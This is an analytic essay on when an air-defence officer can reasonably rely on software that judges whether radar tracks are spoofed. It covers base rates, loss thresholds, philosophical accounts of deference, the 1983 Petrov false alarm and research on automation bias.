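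So "1 in 20,000" is reassuring mostly because false tracks are rare. Software that passed every track would still be right 999 times in 1,000. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, found the same pattern in software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be wrong. But even a poor detector would nearly always be right when it raised no alarm. A long history of correct passes is therefore weak evidence that a detector can catch anything.

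Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested which kind of accuracy figure helps people more. Sixty students did a tracking task for a simulated group of drones while a detector searched the drones' pictures for a threat. To check the pictures, students had to leave the tracking task. One group learned what share of threats and of harmless scenes the detector classified correctly. Another learned how likely the detector was to be right when it raised an alarm and when it didn't. When the less accurate of two detectors raised no alarm, it was right 92% of the time. The second group accepted this result without checking 84% of the time, compared with 38% for the first.

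The second group also scored higher overall, but only because it tracked better, not because it found more threats. Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal rate of acceptance. That seems doubtful, because if checking does more harm than the occasional miss, a person should accept every silence. Still, the experiment suggests that the officer's screen should show *q* and leave out the detector's error rates.

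However, *q* depends on the base rate. The researchers could calculate *q* because they had fixed the share of trials with a threat at 30%. In air defence, the enemy has some control over how often a threat is present.

### The base rate when an adversary chooses what to fake

The officer needs the base rate for tracks that look like an attack, which can be much higher than the rate for all the tracks a radar reports in a year, even if that might be 1 in 1,000. Suppose the radar reports 100,000 tracks, 100 of them false. Of the genuine ones, perhaps 400 look like an attack because they are fast, silent and heading for the city. An enemy who wants to provoke a launch has no reason to fake a routine airliner, so all 100 false tracks look like an attack too. Among the 500 threatening tracks, 1 in 5 is false.

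This is the base rate that matters for the decision to fire. With *p* = 1/5, the chance that a passed track is false rises to 1.2%, nearly 250 times the earlier figure, although the detector is the same. A rejection is also much more likely to be correct, since about 96% of rejected tracks are now false.

The error rates should come from threatening tracks too. Detectors can do much worse on attacks that their makers did not test. If a new kind of attack passes 60% of the time, *q* is 13%, compared with the 20% the officer would have estimated without a detector, so a pass gives them rather little information. The detector could also reject more genuine tracks if low, fast aircraft return messier echoes than airliners.

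An enemy who wants to hide a raid will fake reassuring data. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) think a nuclear peer of the United States is more likely to hide real missiles, because that would make a first strike more effective. They think a weaker state or a terrorist group is more likely to fake a missile attack, perhaps to start a war between others. If they are right, the base rate of fakes depends on different enemies when a screen shows an attack than when it shows none.

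International tension can raise or lower the base rate. If a war raises the number of genuine threatening tracks from 400 to 4,000 and the number of fake ones from 100 to 200, the base rate falls from 20% to about 5%. If only the fakes increase, it rises. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, handled tension by giving strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites or radar, and by treating any two of the three as enough for high confidence in an attack. This accounts for real attacks being more likely in a crisis, but ignores the possibility that fakes are too.

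The enemy may also adjust to the detector. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses a game between a sender, who can lie about a fact, and a receiver with an imperfect lie detector. The sender gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong. If one answer is overwhelmingly likely from the start, the receiver does best to ignore both the message and the detector.

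In less one-sided cases, the sender's best rate of lying depends on the detector. The officer's detector catches 95% of false tracks and passes 99% of genuine ones. When the first rate is lower than the second, as it is here, the sender in the game lies just often enough that a pass leaves the receiver indifferent between believing and disbelieving the message.

The game probably exaggerates the officer's problem, because most tracks come from ordinary aircraft and no enemy controls them all. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to tune detectors to catch more lies, even though they will then wrongly reject more true messages. When both kinds of mistake harm the receiver equally, such detectors make the sender tell the truth at least half the time. In Pawlick and colleagues' numerical examples, though, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal.

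### How low the chance must be before acting

Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on what the officer is about to do. Let *A* be the loss from acting on false data and *B* the loss from failing to act on genuine data. Acting has an expected loss of *qA*, and not acting has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*B*. Acting is better when *qA* < (1 − *q*)*B*, which rearranges to

*q* < *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If acting on false data and failing to act on true data are equally bad, the officer should act whenever the chance that the data are false is below 50%. If acting on false data is 99 times worse, that chance has to be below 1%.

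Alerting the missile crews on a false track wastes some fuel and sleep, while failing to alert them before a real raid could deprive them of minutes they need. If *B* is nine times *A*, the threshold is 90%, and the officer should alert the crews even if the new kind of attack is in use and *q* is 13%. But a missile fired at a false track might home in on a nearby airliner or start a war. If *A* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1%, and a track with a 1.2% chance of being false narrowly fails the test. The same verdict on a track can therefore justify alerting the crews but not firing.

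*B* has to be an average over everything that a genuine track might turn out to be, including an airliner with a broken radio. If most such tracks were airliners, *B* for firing would be negative, and no authenticity verdict could justify a launch, because holding fire would be the better choice even with perfectly authentic data.

Doctors have a version of this formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer's model recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). This is the same rule, with "genuine data" in place of "disease", *B* as the benefit and *A* as the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have not used the model widely because its thresholds looked implausibly different from those seen in practice. The clinicians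 may have been wrong, or the calculations may have left out something they cared about. Officers could well react to the formula in the same way.

Armed forces already reason in a similar way, without the algebra. *Avoiding Fratricide* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a chapter on how forces come to shoot at their own side, compares fighters defending an aircraft carrier with fighters defending a large area. Mistakenly shooting down a friend is equally bad in both cases, but one attacker who gets through can disable the carrier, so *B* is huge there, and during hostilities the Navy assumes that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat. Over a large area, other layers of defence can still stop an intruder, so *B* is smaller and pilots assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have evidence against it.

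The chapter also reports that people who feel in danger need less certainty before they fire. That is reasonable if the danger is real, because *B* has gone up. However, in training exercises, gunners were also much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile just after an attack by "hostile" aircraft. An enemy could exploit that by sending one real attacker before a series of false ones.

### Waiting for another check

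The officer can also wait for more evidence. Say that both kinds of mistake would cost 100 units, and that a camera operator can make a second check. Of the tracks that have passed the first check, the second one passes 10% of the false ones and 95% of the genuine ones. (Both rates have to apply to tracks that already passed. Running the same software again would pass them all again and add nothing.)

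If *q* is 13%, acting now has an expected loss of about 13 units. Waiting and following the second check reduces this to about 6:

0.13 × 0.10 × 100 + 0.87 × 0.05 × 100 ≈ 5.7

The second check averts an expected loss of about 7.5 units, so it is worth making if the delay costs less than that.

If *q* is only 1.2%, the second check is worthless, because even a rejection would raise the chance of falsehood to just 19%. That is below the 50% threshold, so the officer would act anyway. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medicine, that a test is useful only if its result is likely to affect what the doctor does. With these error rates and equal losses, the second check can change the decision only if *q* is between about 5% and 90%, and the range shrinks if waiting does harm. Doctors call the two ends of such a range the testing threshold and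 the test-treatment threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives them from the accuracy of the test and the value of each outcome.

This range depends heavily on the stakes. If the decision is about firing and *A* is 99 times *B*, the officer with a 1.2% chance of falsehood should hold fire for now. A second pass would bring the chance down to about 0.13%, well under the 1% threshold, so the second check is worth as much as 80% of *B*. If the new kind of attack may be in use and *q* is 13%, two passes still leave a 1.6% chance of falsehood. The officer should then hold fire and look for stronger evidence than this second check.

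The harm from waiting usually rises suddenly. If the crews need 90 seconds to launch and reach an aircraft that is four minutes away, the officer can wait two and a half minutes with little harm. Waiting any longer amounts to deciding not to fire. Alerting the crews early helps partly because it can shorten those 90 seconds and leave more time for checking.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model this choice for an intelligence analyst who can warn a leader now or wait for the next signal. In each period, the model updates the chances of different attacks, estimates how soon each could happen, and compares the expected losses from warning now with those from warning later. It also updates the credibility of each source, so a new report can change how much weight the analyst should give to old ones. The officer would need to make the same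 adjustment. If a camera shows empty sky where the software passed a track as authentic, the officer should place less trust in the software's other recent passes.

Blum and Paté-Cornell apply the model to the ten days before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. US analysts had lost all radio contact with the Japanese carriers and reported no sign of movement. They argue that the silence was informative, because a US study from March 1941 had already considered it possible that a raiding force could reach Hawaii without warning. Hindsight may have influenced some of the probabilities they chose. The model also takes a lot of work to build. Just describing how the fleet might move would have taken about 776 subjective estimates, so they used a simple rule instead. Nobody could build such a model in four minutes, so an organisation would have to prepare it in advance.

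Another way to reduce the harm from waiting is to give an order that can still be canceled. For nuclear retaliation, Falcone and colleagues support a proposal by retired Admiral James Winnefeld that would let a US president order a delayed strike and call it off if the warning proves false. They concede that an adversary might fake the warning on several systems and then cut communications before anyone could cancel the strike. That possibility would make an early order very dangerous for a strike that nobody can recall.

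### When nobody knows the numbers

In a war, nobody knows the base rate, and people will disagree about the losses. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that probabilities "may be fuzzy" when little evidence supports them. The calculation can therefore look like false precision.

One response is to treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Barrett and colleagues did this for the chance that leaders would launch missiles after a serious but mistaken warning during a US-Russian crisis, because no past case seemed to apply. For calmer periods they had one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. Including it lowers the average probability from a half to a third. Treating all values as equally likely is an honest way to represent ignorance in a risk study, but the resulting average of a half is a strong assumption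 to use when deciding whether to fire.

It seems better for the officer to try a wide range of values and see which decisions stay the same. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a city or a war. The table gives the largest ratio *A*/*B* at which a pass still justifies acting, first for a detector that passes 5% of false data and then for one that passes 60%. Both pass 99% of genuine data.

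| Base rate | *q* if 5% of false data pass | Largest *A*/*B* | *q* if 60% pass | Largest *A*/*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 19,800 | 0.06% | 1,650 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 1,960 | 0.6% | 163 |
| 1 in 5 | 1.2% | 79 | 13% | 6.6 |
| 1 in 2 | 4.8% | 20 | 38% | 1.7 |

Alerting the crews is justified in every row as long as a false alert does less harm than a missed raid, so the officer does not need to know the base rate or how well the detector handles new attacks. With *A* at 99 times *B*, a pass justifies firing in the first two rows but not in the last two, even if the detector works as well as it did in trials. If the officer cannot rule out a base rate of 1 in 5, the verdict alone should not decide whether to fire.

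A planner can also run the calculation backwards. At a base rate of 1 in 5 and a ratio of 99, a pass would justify firing only if the detector missed fewer than 4% of the false tracks that the enemy actually sends. Testers may be able to judge whether a miss rate that low is plausible, even if nobody can give the exact rate.

A weakness of this method is that, like the medical model, it assumes that the probabilities and the losses are independent. This is reasonable in medicine, because a disease does not become more common when treating it by mistake would be harmful. But an enemy has most to gain from faking the readings that would provoke the most damaging mistakes, so the base rate is likely to be highest where *A* is largest. For an order to fire, it is therefore safer to plan with the lower rows of the table.

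## When relying on the verdict is reasonable

The air-defence officer did not measure the detector's error rates and cannot repeat the tests in four minutes, so relying on the verdict means taking someone else's word for most of what matters. Philosophers have long argued about when it is reasonable to take an expert's word, and some now apply those arguments to software.

### Reliance, trust, belief and acceptance

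A person relies on a verdict when they act on it without confirming it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call reliance appropriate when a person who was wrong follows correct advice, or a person who was right ignores bad advice. Researchers can apply this standard in an experiment because they know the answers. The officer doesn't, so whether it is reasonable to rely on the verdict must depend on what the officer can know at the time, and a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

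Trust is an attitude, and either trust or reliance can exist without the other. An officer may trust the software but wait for the camera because the rules require it, or distrust the software but rely on it because nothing else is available.

Belief comes in degrees and should depend only on the evidence. If a track has a 1.2% chance of being false, the officer should be nearly sure that it is genuine, whatever order they are considering. Accepting the verdict means treating it as settled for a particular action, so acceptance can also depend on the stakes. The officer can accept the verdict for alerting the crews but not for firing, while being equally sure of the track in both cases. People can even accept what they don't believe, as when a navy crew treats every unknown aircraft as hostile without necessarily thinking that most of them are.

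The argument for relying on the software is about acceptance:

- P1. On this question and in these conditions, the software errs less than the alternatives open to the operator.
- P2. The operator, or the organisation vouching for the software, has evidence for P1 that covers present conditions.
- P3. The operator has no defeater at hand, meaning a fact that removes the reason for accepting the verdict in this case.
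- P4. The remaining chance of error is below the threshold for this action.
- Therefore, accepting the verdict is reasonable.

The argument needs both P1, which is a comparison, and P4, which is an absolute limit. Software that is wrong 10% of the time may be much better than an officer who is wrong 30% of the time and still be too unreliable to justify firing. And if a camera operator could give a better answer just as quickly, relying on the software would be a mistake, however rare its errors.

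### Fewer errors than the alternatives

The officer can combine the software's verdict with their own judgement, and the combination might do better than either alone. Reading P1 as a comparison between only the software and an unaided person leaves out this option.

Ferrario and colleagues say that a person and a machine achieve complementarity on a set of cases if their joint error is smaller than the error of either one alone. This seems to be rare. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of more than 100 studies, in which people with AI often did better than people without it, but on average did not beat whichever of the two was better alone. On prediction tasks, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. If the software is clearly better than the officer, these results favour simply following it.

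However, counting errors can be misleading when some are much worse than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 threatening tracks are false. As before, the software passes 5% of false tracks and 99% of genuine ones. The officer, judging alone, would pass 40% of false tracks and 80% of genuine ones, and the officer's mistakes are independent of the software's. Failing to fire on a genuine track counts as 1 unit of loss, and firing on a false one counts as 99.

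| Rule | False tracks fired on | Genuine tracks not fired on | Total errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the officer | 80 | 160 | 240 | 8,080 |
| Follow the software | 10 | 8 | 18 | 998 |
| Fire only if both pass the track | 4 | 166 | 170 | 562 |
| Never fire | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Following the software gives the fewest errors, but it causes more harm than never firing. Requiring both the software and the officer to pass the track produces nine times as many errors but the least harm, even though the officer is a poor judge. So "errs less" in P1 has to mean "causes less expected harm". The best rule for firing may also differ from the best rule for alerting the crews.

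This result depends on the two judgements being independent. If the same ten false tracks fool both the officer and the software, asking the officer only adds wrong rejections. An officer who has already seen the word "authentic" may not judge independently, for psychological reasons that the next section covers.

The AI should also be compared with the person actually on duty. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions can use up. Wood and Rebera think a commander should normally avoid opaque software, but should consider it when doing without would exhaust the judgement needed for other decisions. An officer who might be a useful second judge of one track may not be when handling forty at the end of a night shift.

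### Evidence that covers present conditions

The most obvious evidence for P1 is the software's track record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism supports using it, because under that theory a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. People rely on their eyesight in this way without knowing any optics.

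Opponents want to know how the software reached its answer, but many learned detectors are opaque. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defines a process as opaque to a person who cannot access and survey every step of its justification. Opponents argue that if nobody can survey the steps, nobody is justified in believing the result.

Durán (2025) rejects this demand in *Beyond transparency*, but he does not think a good score is enough either. One of his examples is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016, using about 1,850 identity photographs, to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of the method. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because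 facial features are not evidence of crime.

Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, defines a reliable algorithm as one that tends to give true outputs across the cases where people use it. The evidence for reliability includes its past record, but also how engineers built and maintain it, whether it applies sound science, and whether experts can criticise and correct it. For the officer's detector, one might ask whether there is a physical reason why retransmitted pulses should look different, whether people outside the company have tried to fool it, and whether anyone tells operators when an update changes its behaviour.

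This seems a better standard than a test score, but it is vague. Durán and his co-authors accept that the weight of each kind of evidence depends on the context and on the values of the relevant community. An organisation under pressure to deploy a detector could easily give the most weight to whatever evidence it has.

Durán also seems too quick to dismiss looking inside the software. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study of trust in military AI, retells the story of a program that distinguished huskies from wolves very well, but that researchers found was detecting snow in the background. Examining how a detector works may not prove that it is reliable, but it can reveal flaws that make it unreliable.

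That is a job for testers, who have months to do it. An explanation on the officer's screen could do harm. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People were better at telling the difference when they had a source they could check or an inconsistency they could notice. The officer can check a message like "no object on camera 3 at this bearing", but not one like "pulse shape abnormal".

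A record also has to come from cases like the present one, and it isn't obvious how similar they must be. The detector may have one record for all tracks, another for fast and silent tracks, and another for those since the last update. Narrowing the group excludes irrelevant cases, which make up most of the broadest record, but it may leave only a handful.

A rough calculation shows how many are needed. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1 in 5, the detector had to miss fewer than 4% of false tracks for a pass to justify firing. If the detector misses a share *m* of them, the chance that it catches *n* independent test fakes in a row is

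(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With *m* at 4%, this first falls below 5% when *n* is 74. Testers would therefore need the AI to catch about 74 fakes of the relevant kind, without a miss, before they could be reasonably confident that its true miss rate was below 4%. They might have to repeat the test after a major update. They also have to guess what kind of fakes the enemy will use, because they will not have samples from the enemy.

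Experience in the field gives operators less reason to trust an AI's verdicts than it seems to. Pfaff thinks past performance is a sensible basis for trusting software that identifies objects, because people can look at the sensor data and see whether there is a tank. Past performance helps much less with software that predicts what an enemy will do. Authenticity verdicts fall somewhere between these cases. There is a right answer, but operators may never learn it, so when the AI passes fake data and nobody notices, they may count that as a success. Operators at the plant that Stuxnet attacked could have treated every replayed reading as further proof that their displays worked.

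P1 and P2 do not require AI to have expertise. Sailors can reasonably rely on a barometer, which has none. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that even highly accurate AI cannot have genuine expertise, and opposes the view that people have an obligation to rely on its predictions. This may be right, but it is compatible with P1 and P2.

### Whether a deferring operator can notice defeaters

Philosophers call a defeater "rebutting" if it is evidence that the data are false, such as a camera image of empty sky where the track shows an aircraft. They call it "undercutting" if it removes the reason to trust the verdict without being evidence about the aircraft, such as a message that a technician has loaded the wrong version of the software.

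P3 requires that the officer has neither kind of defeater. But an officer who has left the whole question to the software might not recognise an obvious defeater. Whether this happens depends partly on what deferring involves, which philosophers dispute.

The case for complete deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the officer is wrong more often than the software. The officer could form an opinion, give the software's verdict extra weight, and go with whichever side comes out ahead. Whenever that means following the software, the officer will be wrong as often as the software is. Whenever it means overruling the software, the officer will be wrong at their own, higher rate. Raz concludes that the officer would do best to let the software's judgement replace their own. (Raz was writing about human authorities.)

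Linda Zagzebski extended this argument to belief in general. She holds that an authority's judgement is a preemptive reason, meaning that it replaces a person's other reasons instead of being weighed against them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support this view. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

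Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions as strong evidence alongside everything else. She argues that if an authority's word replaces all of a person's other reasons, the person has no reason left to reject an absurd claim. She also says that following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful would do better than both the rats and the people. That is true only if people can tell which claims are highly doubtful. Raz's argument is strongest when they can't, and an officer looking at a well-made fake may be in that position.

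In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a more limited kind of replacement. An expert's judgement replaces only the reasons the expert has presumably already considered, because using them again would count them twice. Reasons the expert lacked still count. The person still has the replaced reasons in mind, so a claim can still seem absurd, but that impression is not a good reason to reject it.

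The officer in the command post should therefore give little weight to their own impression that the echo looks solid, because the software has measured the same echo much more precisely. But they should take into account that an enemy drone with a transmitter was seen near the radar an hour ago, because the software has no access to such reports.

Grundmann assumes that experts have typically considered all the relevant evidence a layperson has. This is plausible for a physicist but usually false for detection software, which uses only its inputs. So even on his view, a verdict from narrow software should replace very few of the officer's reasons. To know which ones, the officer needs a list of the evidence the software uses, which may be more useful than an explanation of how it works.

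In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sides with Lackey and treats an AI's output as one reason among others. But he proposes deferring by default and withholding or reconsidering deference in four situations. In practice, this is close to Grundmann's limited replacement. The examples below apply Lange's rule to the officer.

| Lange's reason to withhold deference | Example in the command post |
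|---|---|
| The question lies outside the domain for which the AI has been validated | The makers tested the detector on aircraft, and the track is a slow drone |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The detector passed two tracks this week that turned out to be false |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | A second radar at another site shows nothing |
| The user has evidence that the AI probably did not consider | A patrol has reported an enemy transmitter nearby |

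A table like this could hang on the wall of the command post. It would help with a weakness in P3, which an operator could satisfy by never looking. "At hand" should include anything the officer could find in the time available without neglecting something more important. In four minutes, that probably means glancing at the second radar and asking the camera operator one question, but not investigating the software.

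### The remaining chance of error

P4 compares the chance that data that passed verification are false with the threshold for the action. This is difficult mainly because that chance has to include doubts about the evidence in P2, and people easily leave those doubts out.

If 1 in 5 tracks is false and the officer's detector works as it did in trials, a track that passes has a 1.2% chance of being false. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the enemy is using the new kind of attack, which passes 60% of the time, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%, and the chance that a passed track is false rises to 2.6%. Acting on a pass is then justified only if acting on false data is at most 38 times as bad as failing to act on genuine data. The limit was 79 times before, so a 1 in 10 chance that the trials no longer apply roughly halves it.

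### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, and tensions with the United States were high. Oko reported a launch from the United States, rated the report highly reliable, and then reported four more launches.

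According to bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, the warning passed the prescribed checks, and regulations required Petrov to report it. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that he did not send it to his superiors and looked for a computer malfunction. There were no missiles. The software had misread real sunlight, so a check for forgery would not have helped. But like the air-defence officer, Petrov had to decide whether to accept a machine's verdict with only minutes to check it.

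He doubted the warning partly because his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles seemed too few. Oko was fairly new, and he did not fully trust it. RFE/RL reports that ground radars had still not confirmed the launches minutes later, and quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut". According to bidt, he also did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths.

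Petrov's best evidence was probably the number of missiles reported, which was five. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real American attack would begin with so few missiles 1 time in 100, and that a false alarm would show so few half the time. The report of five would then multiply the odds of a false alarm by 50. If Petrov had otherwise thought the two equally likely, the chance of a real attack would fall to about 2%. This reasoning depends on Soviet assumptions about American plans. If the United States had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at command posts, the same inference could have been disastrous.

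The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence at first, since ground radars cannot detect missiles still below the horizon. Reluctance to cause millions of deaths was a good reason to demand more certainty before accepting the warning, but it was not evidence about the missiles.

Many accounts credit the outcome to human judgement. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* says Petrov likely saved both countries from annihilation. On this reading, he noticed something that the prescribed checks had missed, and a more obedient officer might have started a nuclear war.

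A more sceptical reading is that Petrov's decision may not have been decisive. His job was to pass on warnings, and the people who would have decided how to respond might have had the same doubts. A 2013 Daily Kos post, *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago*, says that an automated alert had already gone to the general staff because the system had reported five missiles. If that is right, his silence did not keep the warning from them, though his assessment may still have influenced them.

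The outcome is also weak evidence of how good Petrov's judgement was. WGBH writes that he "guessed correctly", which may be fair. Pfaff notes that a failed military plan may have been the best one available, while a successful one may rest on spurious correlations. The same applies to a decision to ignore a warning. To judge Petrov's way of deciding, one would need to know how it would perform over many warnings, including real ones. Stories like his are also a biased sample, because an officer who passed on a false alarm that his superiors then dismissed would not be famous.

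The four premises give a more useful assessment because they do not depend on the outcome. Oko could detect launches that Petrov had no way of seeing, so P1 may well have been true in general, but there was little evidence for it because the system was new. The small number of missiles was a defeater. Even Grundmann would let Petrov use it if Oko only counted missiles and did not use information about American strategy, as seems likely. And the threshold for accepting a warning that might lead to nuclear war should be extremely high. Petrov was therefore right not to accept the warning.

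It doesn't follow that he was right to treat the warning as a false alarm. That conclusion needed its own evidence. With a 2% chance of a real attack, the most defensible choice was probably to pass the warning on with his reasons for doubting it, if he could expect his superiors to listen. If he thought they would launch regardless, keeping quiet was easier to defend.

### Practical judgement and what the software leaves out

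bidt's authors worry that there will be no room for such doubts in future, because warning times are getting shorter and staff "can only believe what the machine delivers". This overstates the problem a little. Even an operator who can't check a verdict can decline to accept it for a drastic action.

Wood and Rebera are more optimistic about people. They argue that experienced soldiers can see what matters in a situation in ways nobody could write down as rules, and that this ability helps them use software they do not understand. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns from small cues what the animal is likely to do.

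Petrov's case supports this only in part. His main reason was that a real attack should involve more than five missiles, and Oko's designers could easily have made that a rule. But they could not have written rules for mistakes they had not foreseen, and people seem most useful for noticing those.

The comparison with animal handlers has a more serious problem. A handler sees right away when a dog gets something wrong, whereas an operator may never learn which of the tracks the software passed were false. Without that feedback, years of experience may make operators more confident in the software but no better at recognising when it fails. Exercises with planted fakes could provide some of that feedback if the organisers told operators afterwards which tracks were false and what they could have noticed.

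## Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of weighing the available evidence. Petrov would have shown it if he had reported an attack because the computer rated its warning highly reliable, without wondering why there were only five missiles. Automation bias threatens reasonable reliance because an operator may overlook a plainly visible reason to doubt the software, or notice it and follow the software anyway.

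This can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows an incorrect cue despite contradictory information. The air-defence officer would make this error by firing at a spoofed track marked "authentic" while a camera shows empty sky. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt, despite other information that something is wrong. The officer would make this error by ignoring a phone call about engines overhead because the screen is empty. When the AI wrongly passes sensor data as authentic, it can lead to a commission error if the attacker has added an aircraft, or an omission error if the attacker has hidden one.

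### Bias, complacency and bad luck

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a person who follows a wrong automated verdict shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. They mean evidence that the person could have recognised with full effort and the expertise their job requires. A patrol's report of an enemy transmitter counts if it is lying on the officer's desk, but an irregularity in the recorded pulses does not count if a laboratory would need a week to find it.

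The same shot at the same false track can therefore have several explanations:

| What happened before the officer fired | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The officer looked at the camera and the second radar, and both seemed to confirm the track | Deference that may have been justified but went wrong |
| The camera showed empty sky, and the officer had time to look but didn't | Automation bias |
| The officer saw the empty sky but followed the verdict because the software is usually right | Automation bias |
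| The officer had 20 tracks to approve in a minute and could not look at anything else | An unreasonable workload |

Researchers define complacency as detecting fewer malfunctions when supervising a machine than when doing the job by hand. It overlaps with automation bias, but automation bias concerns what people decide rather than how well they watch the system.

Labelling a failure as automation bias can affect who gets the blame. Some writers have applied the label to Israel's use of Lavender, software that listed possible targets in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues disagree, arguing that if analysts had only seconds to approve each target, as early reports claimed, they had no real chance to check, and the fault lay in how the army used the software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender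 reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On either account, teaching the analysts about automation bias would not have solved the problem.

### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow a cue without consulting available contrary evidence, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the cue anyway. The terms refer to how much the person has engaged with the evidence, so weak bias can do as much damage as strong bias.

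In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, cited as an example of weak automation bias, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with having no software. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

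Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested for automation bias by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own estimate in favour of the AI's. This improved accuracy 29 times. The other 38 times, or 7% of all cases, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

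The experts may have been unsure of themselves and had good reason to think the AI was better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust means trusting a system more than its abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether these 38 cases were overtrust. Someone who follows a more accurate adviser will still sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and chance could easily produce a difference of 38 bad changes to 29 good ones.

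Another of their examples is more convincing. A loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. A scoring system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, but follows it anyway because it has usually been right. The mistake is clear before anyone learns whether the applicant repays, because the officer ignored an undercutting defeater. Looking for ignored defeaters seems a better test of strong bias than counting bad outcomes.

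Experimental evidence also suggests that people follow AI advice against their own firm judgement. In a study by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants saw how a stranger had behaved earlier in a game, then decided whether to cooperate with them. Among participants who thought the stranger was very likely to refuse cooperation, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged it. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

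### Why people over-rely

One explanation is that people tend to avoid mental work when they have a shortcut, and accepting an automated verdict is a convenient one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Even having to open a second window to see the camera image could make the officer less likely to check the verdict.

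Lyell and Coiera found in a 2017 review that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, such as reading a scan. Researchers traditionally blamed divided attention, since pilots and controllers do several things at once, and it probably does contribute. Giving the officer fewer duties might therefore help without solving the problem.

Some people also credit machines with more authority than they have. In a 1998 experiment with 84 students, Dijkstra and colleagues presented identical reasoning as advice from either a computer system or a person, and students rated the computer's advice as more objective and rational. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an extreme case, the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Officials found it easier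 to believe in hundreds of thieves than in a software fault, although the number of accusations should itself have been a reason to stop trusting the system.

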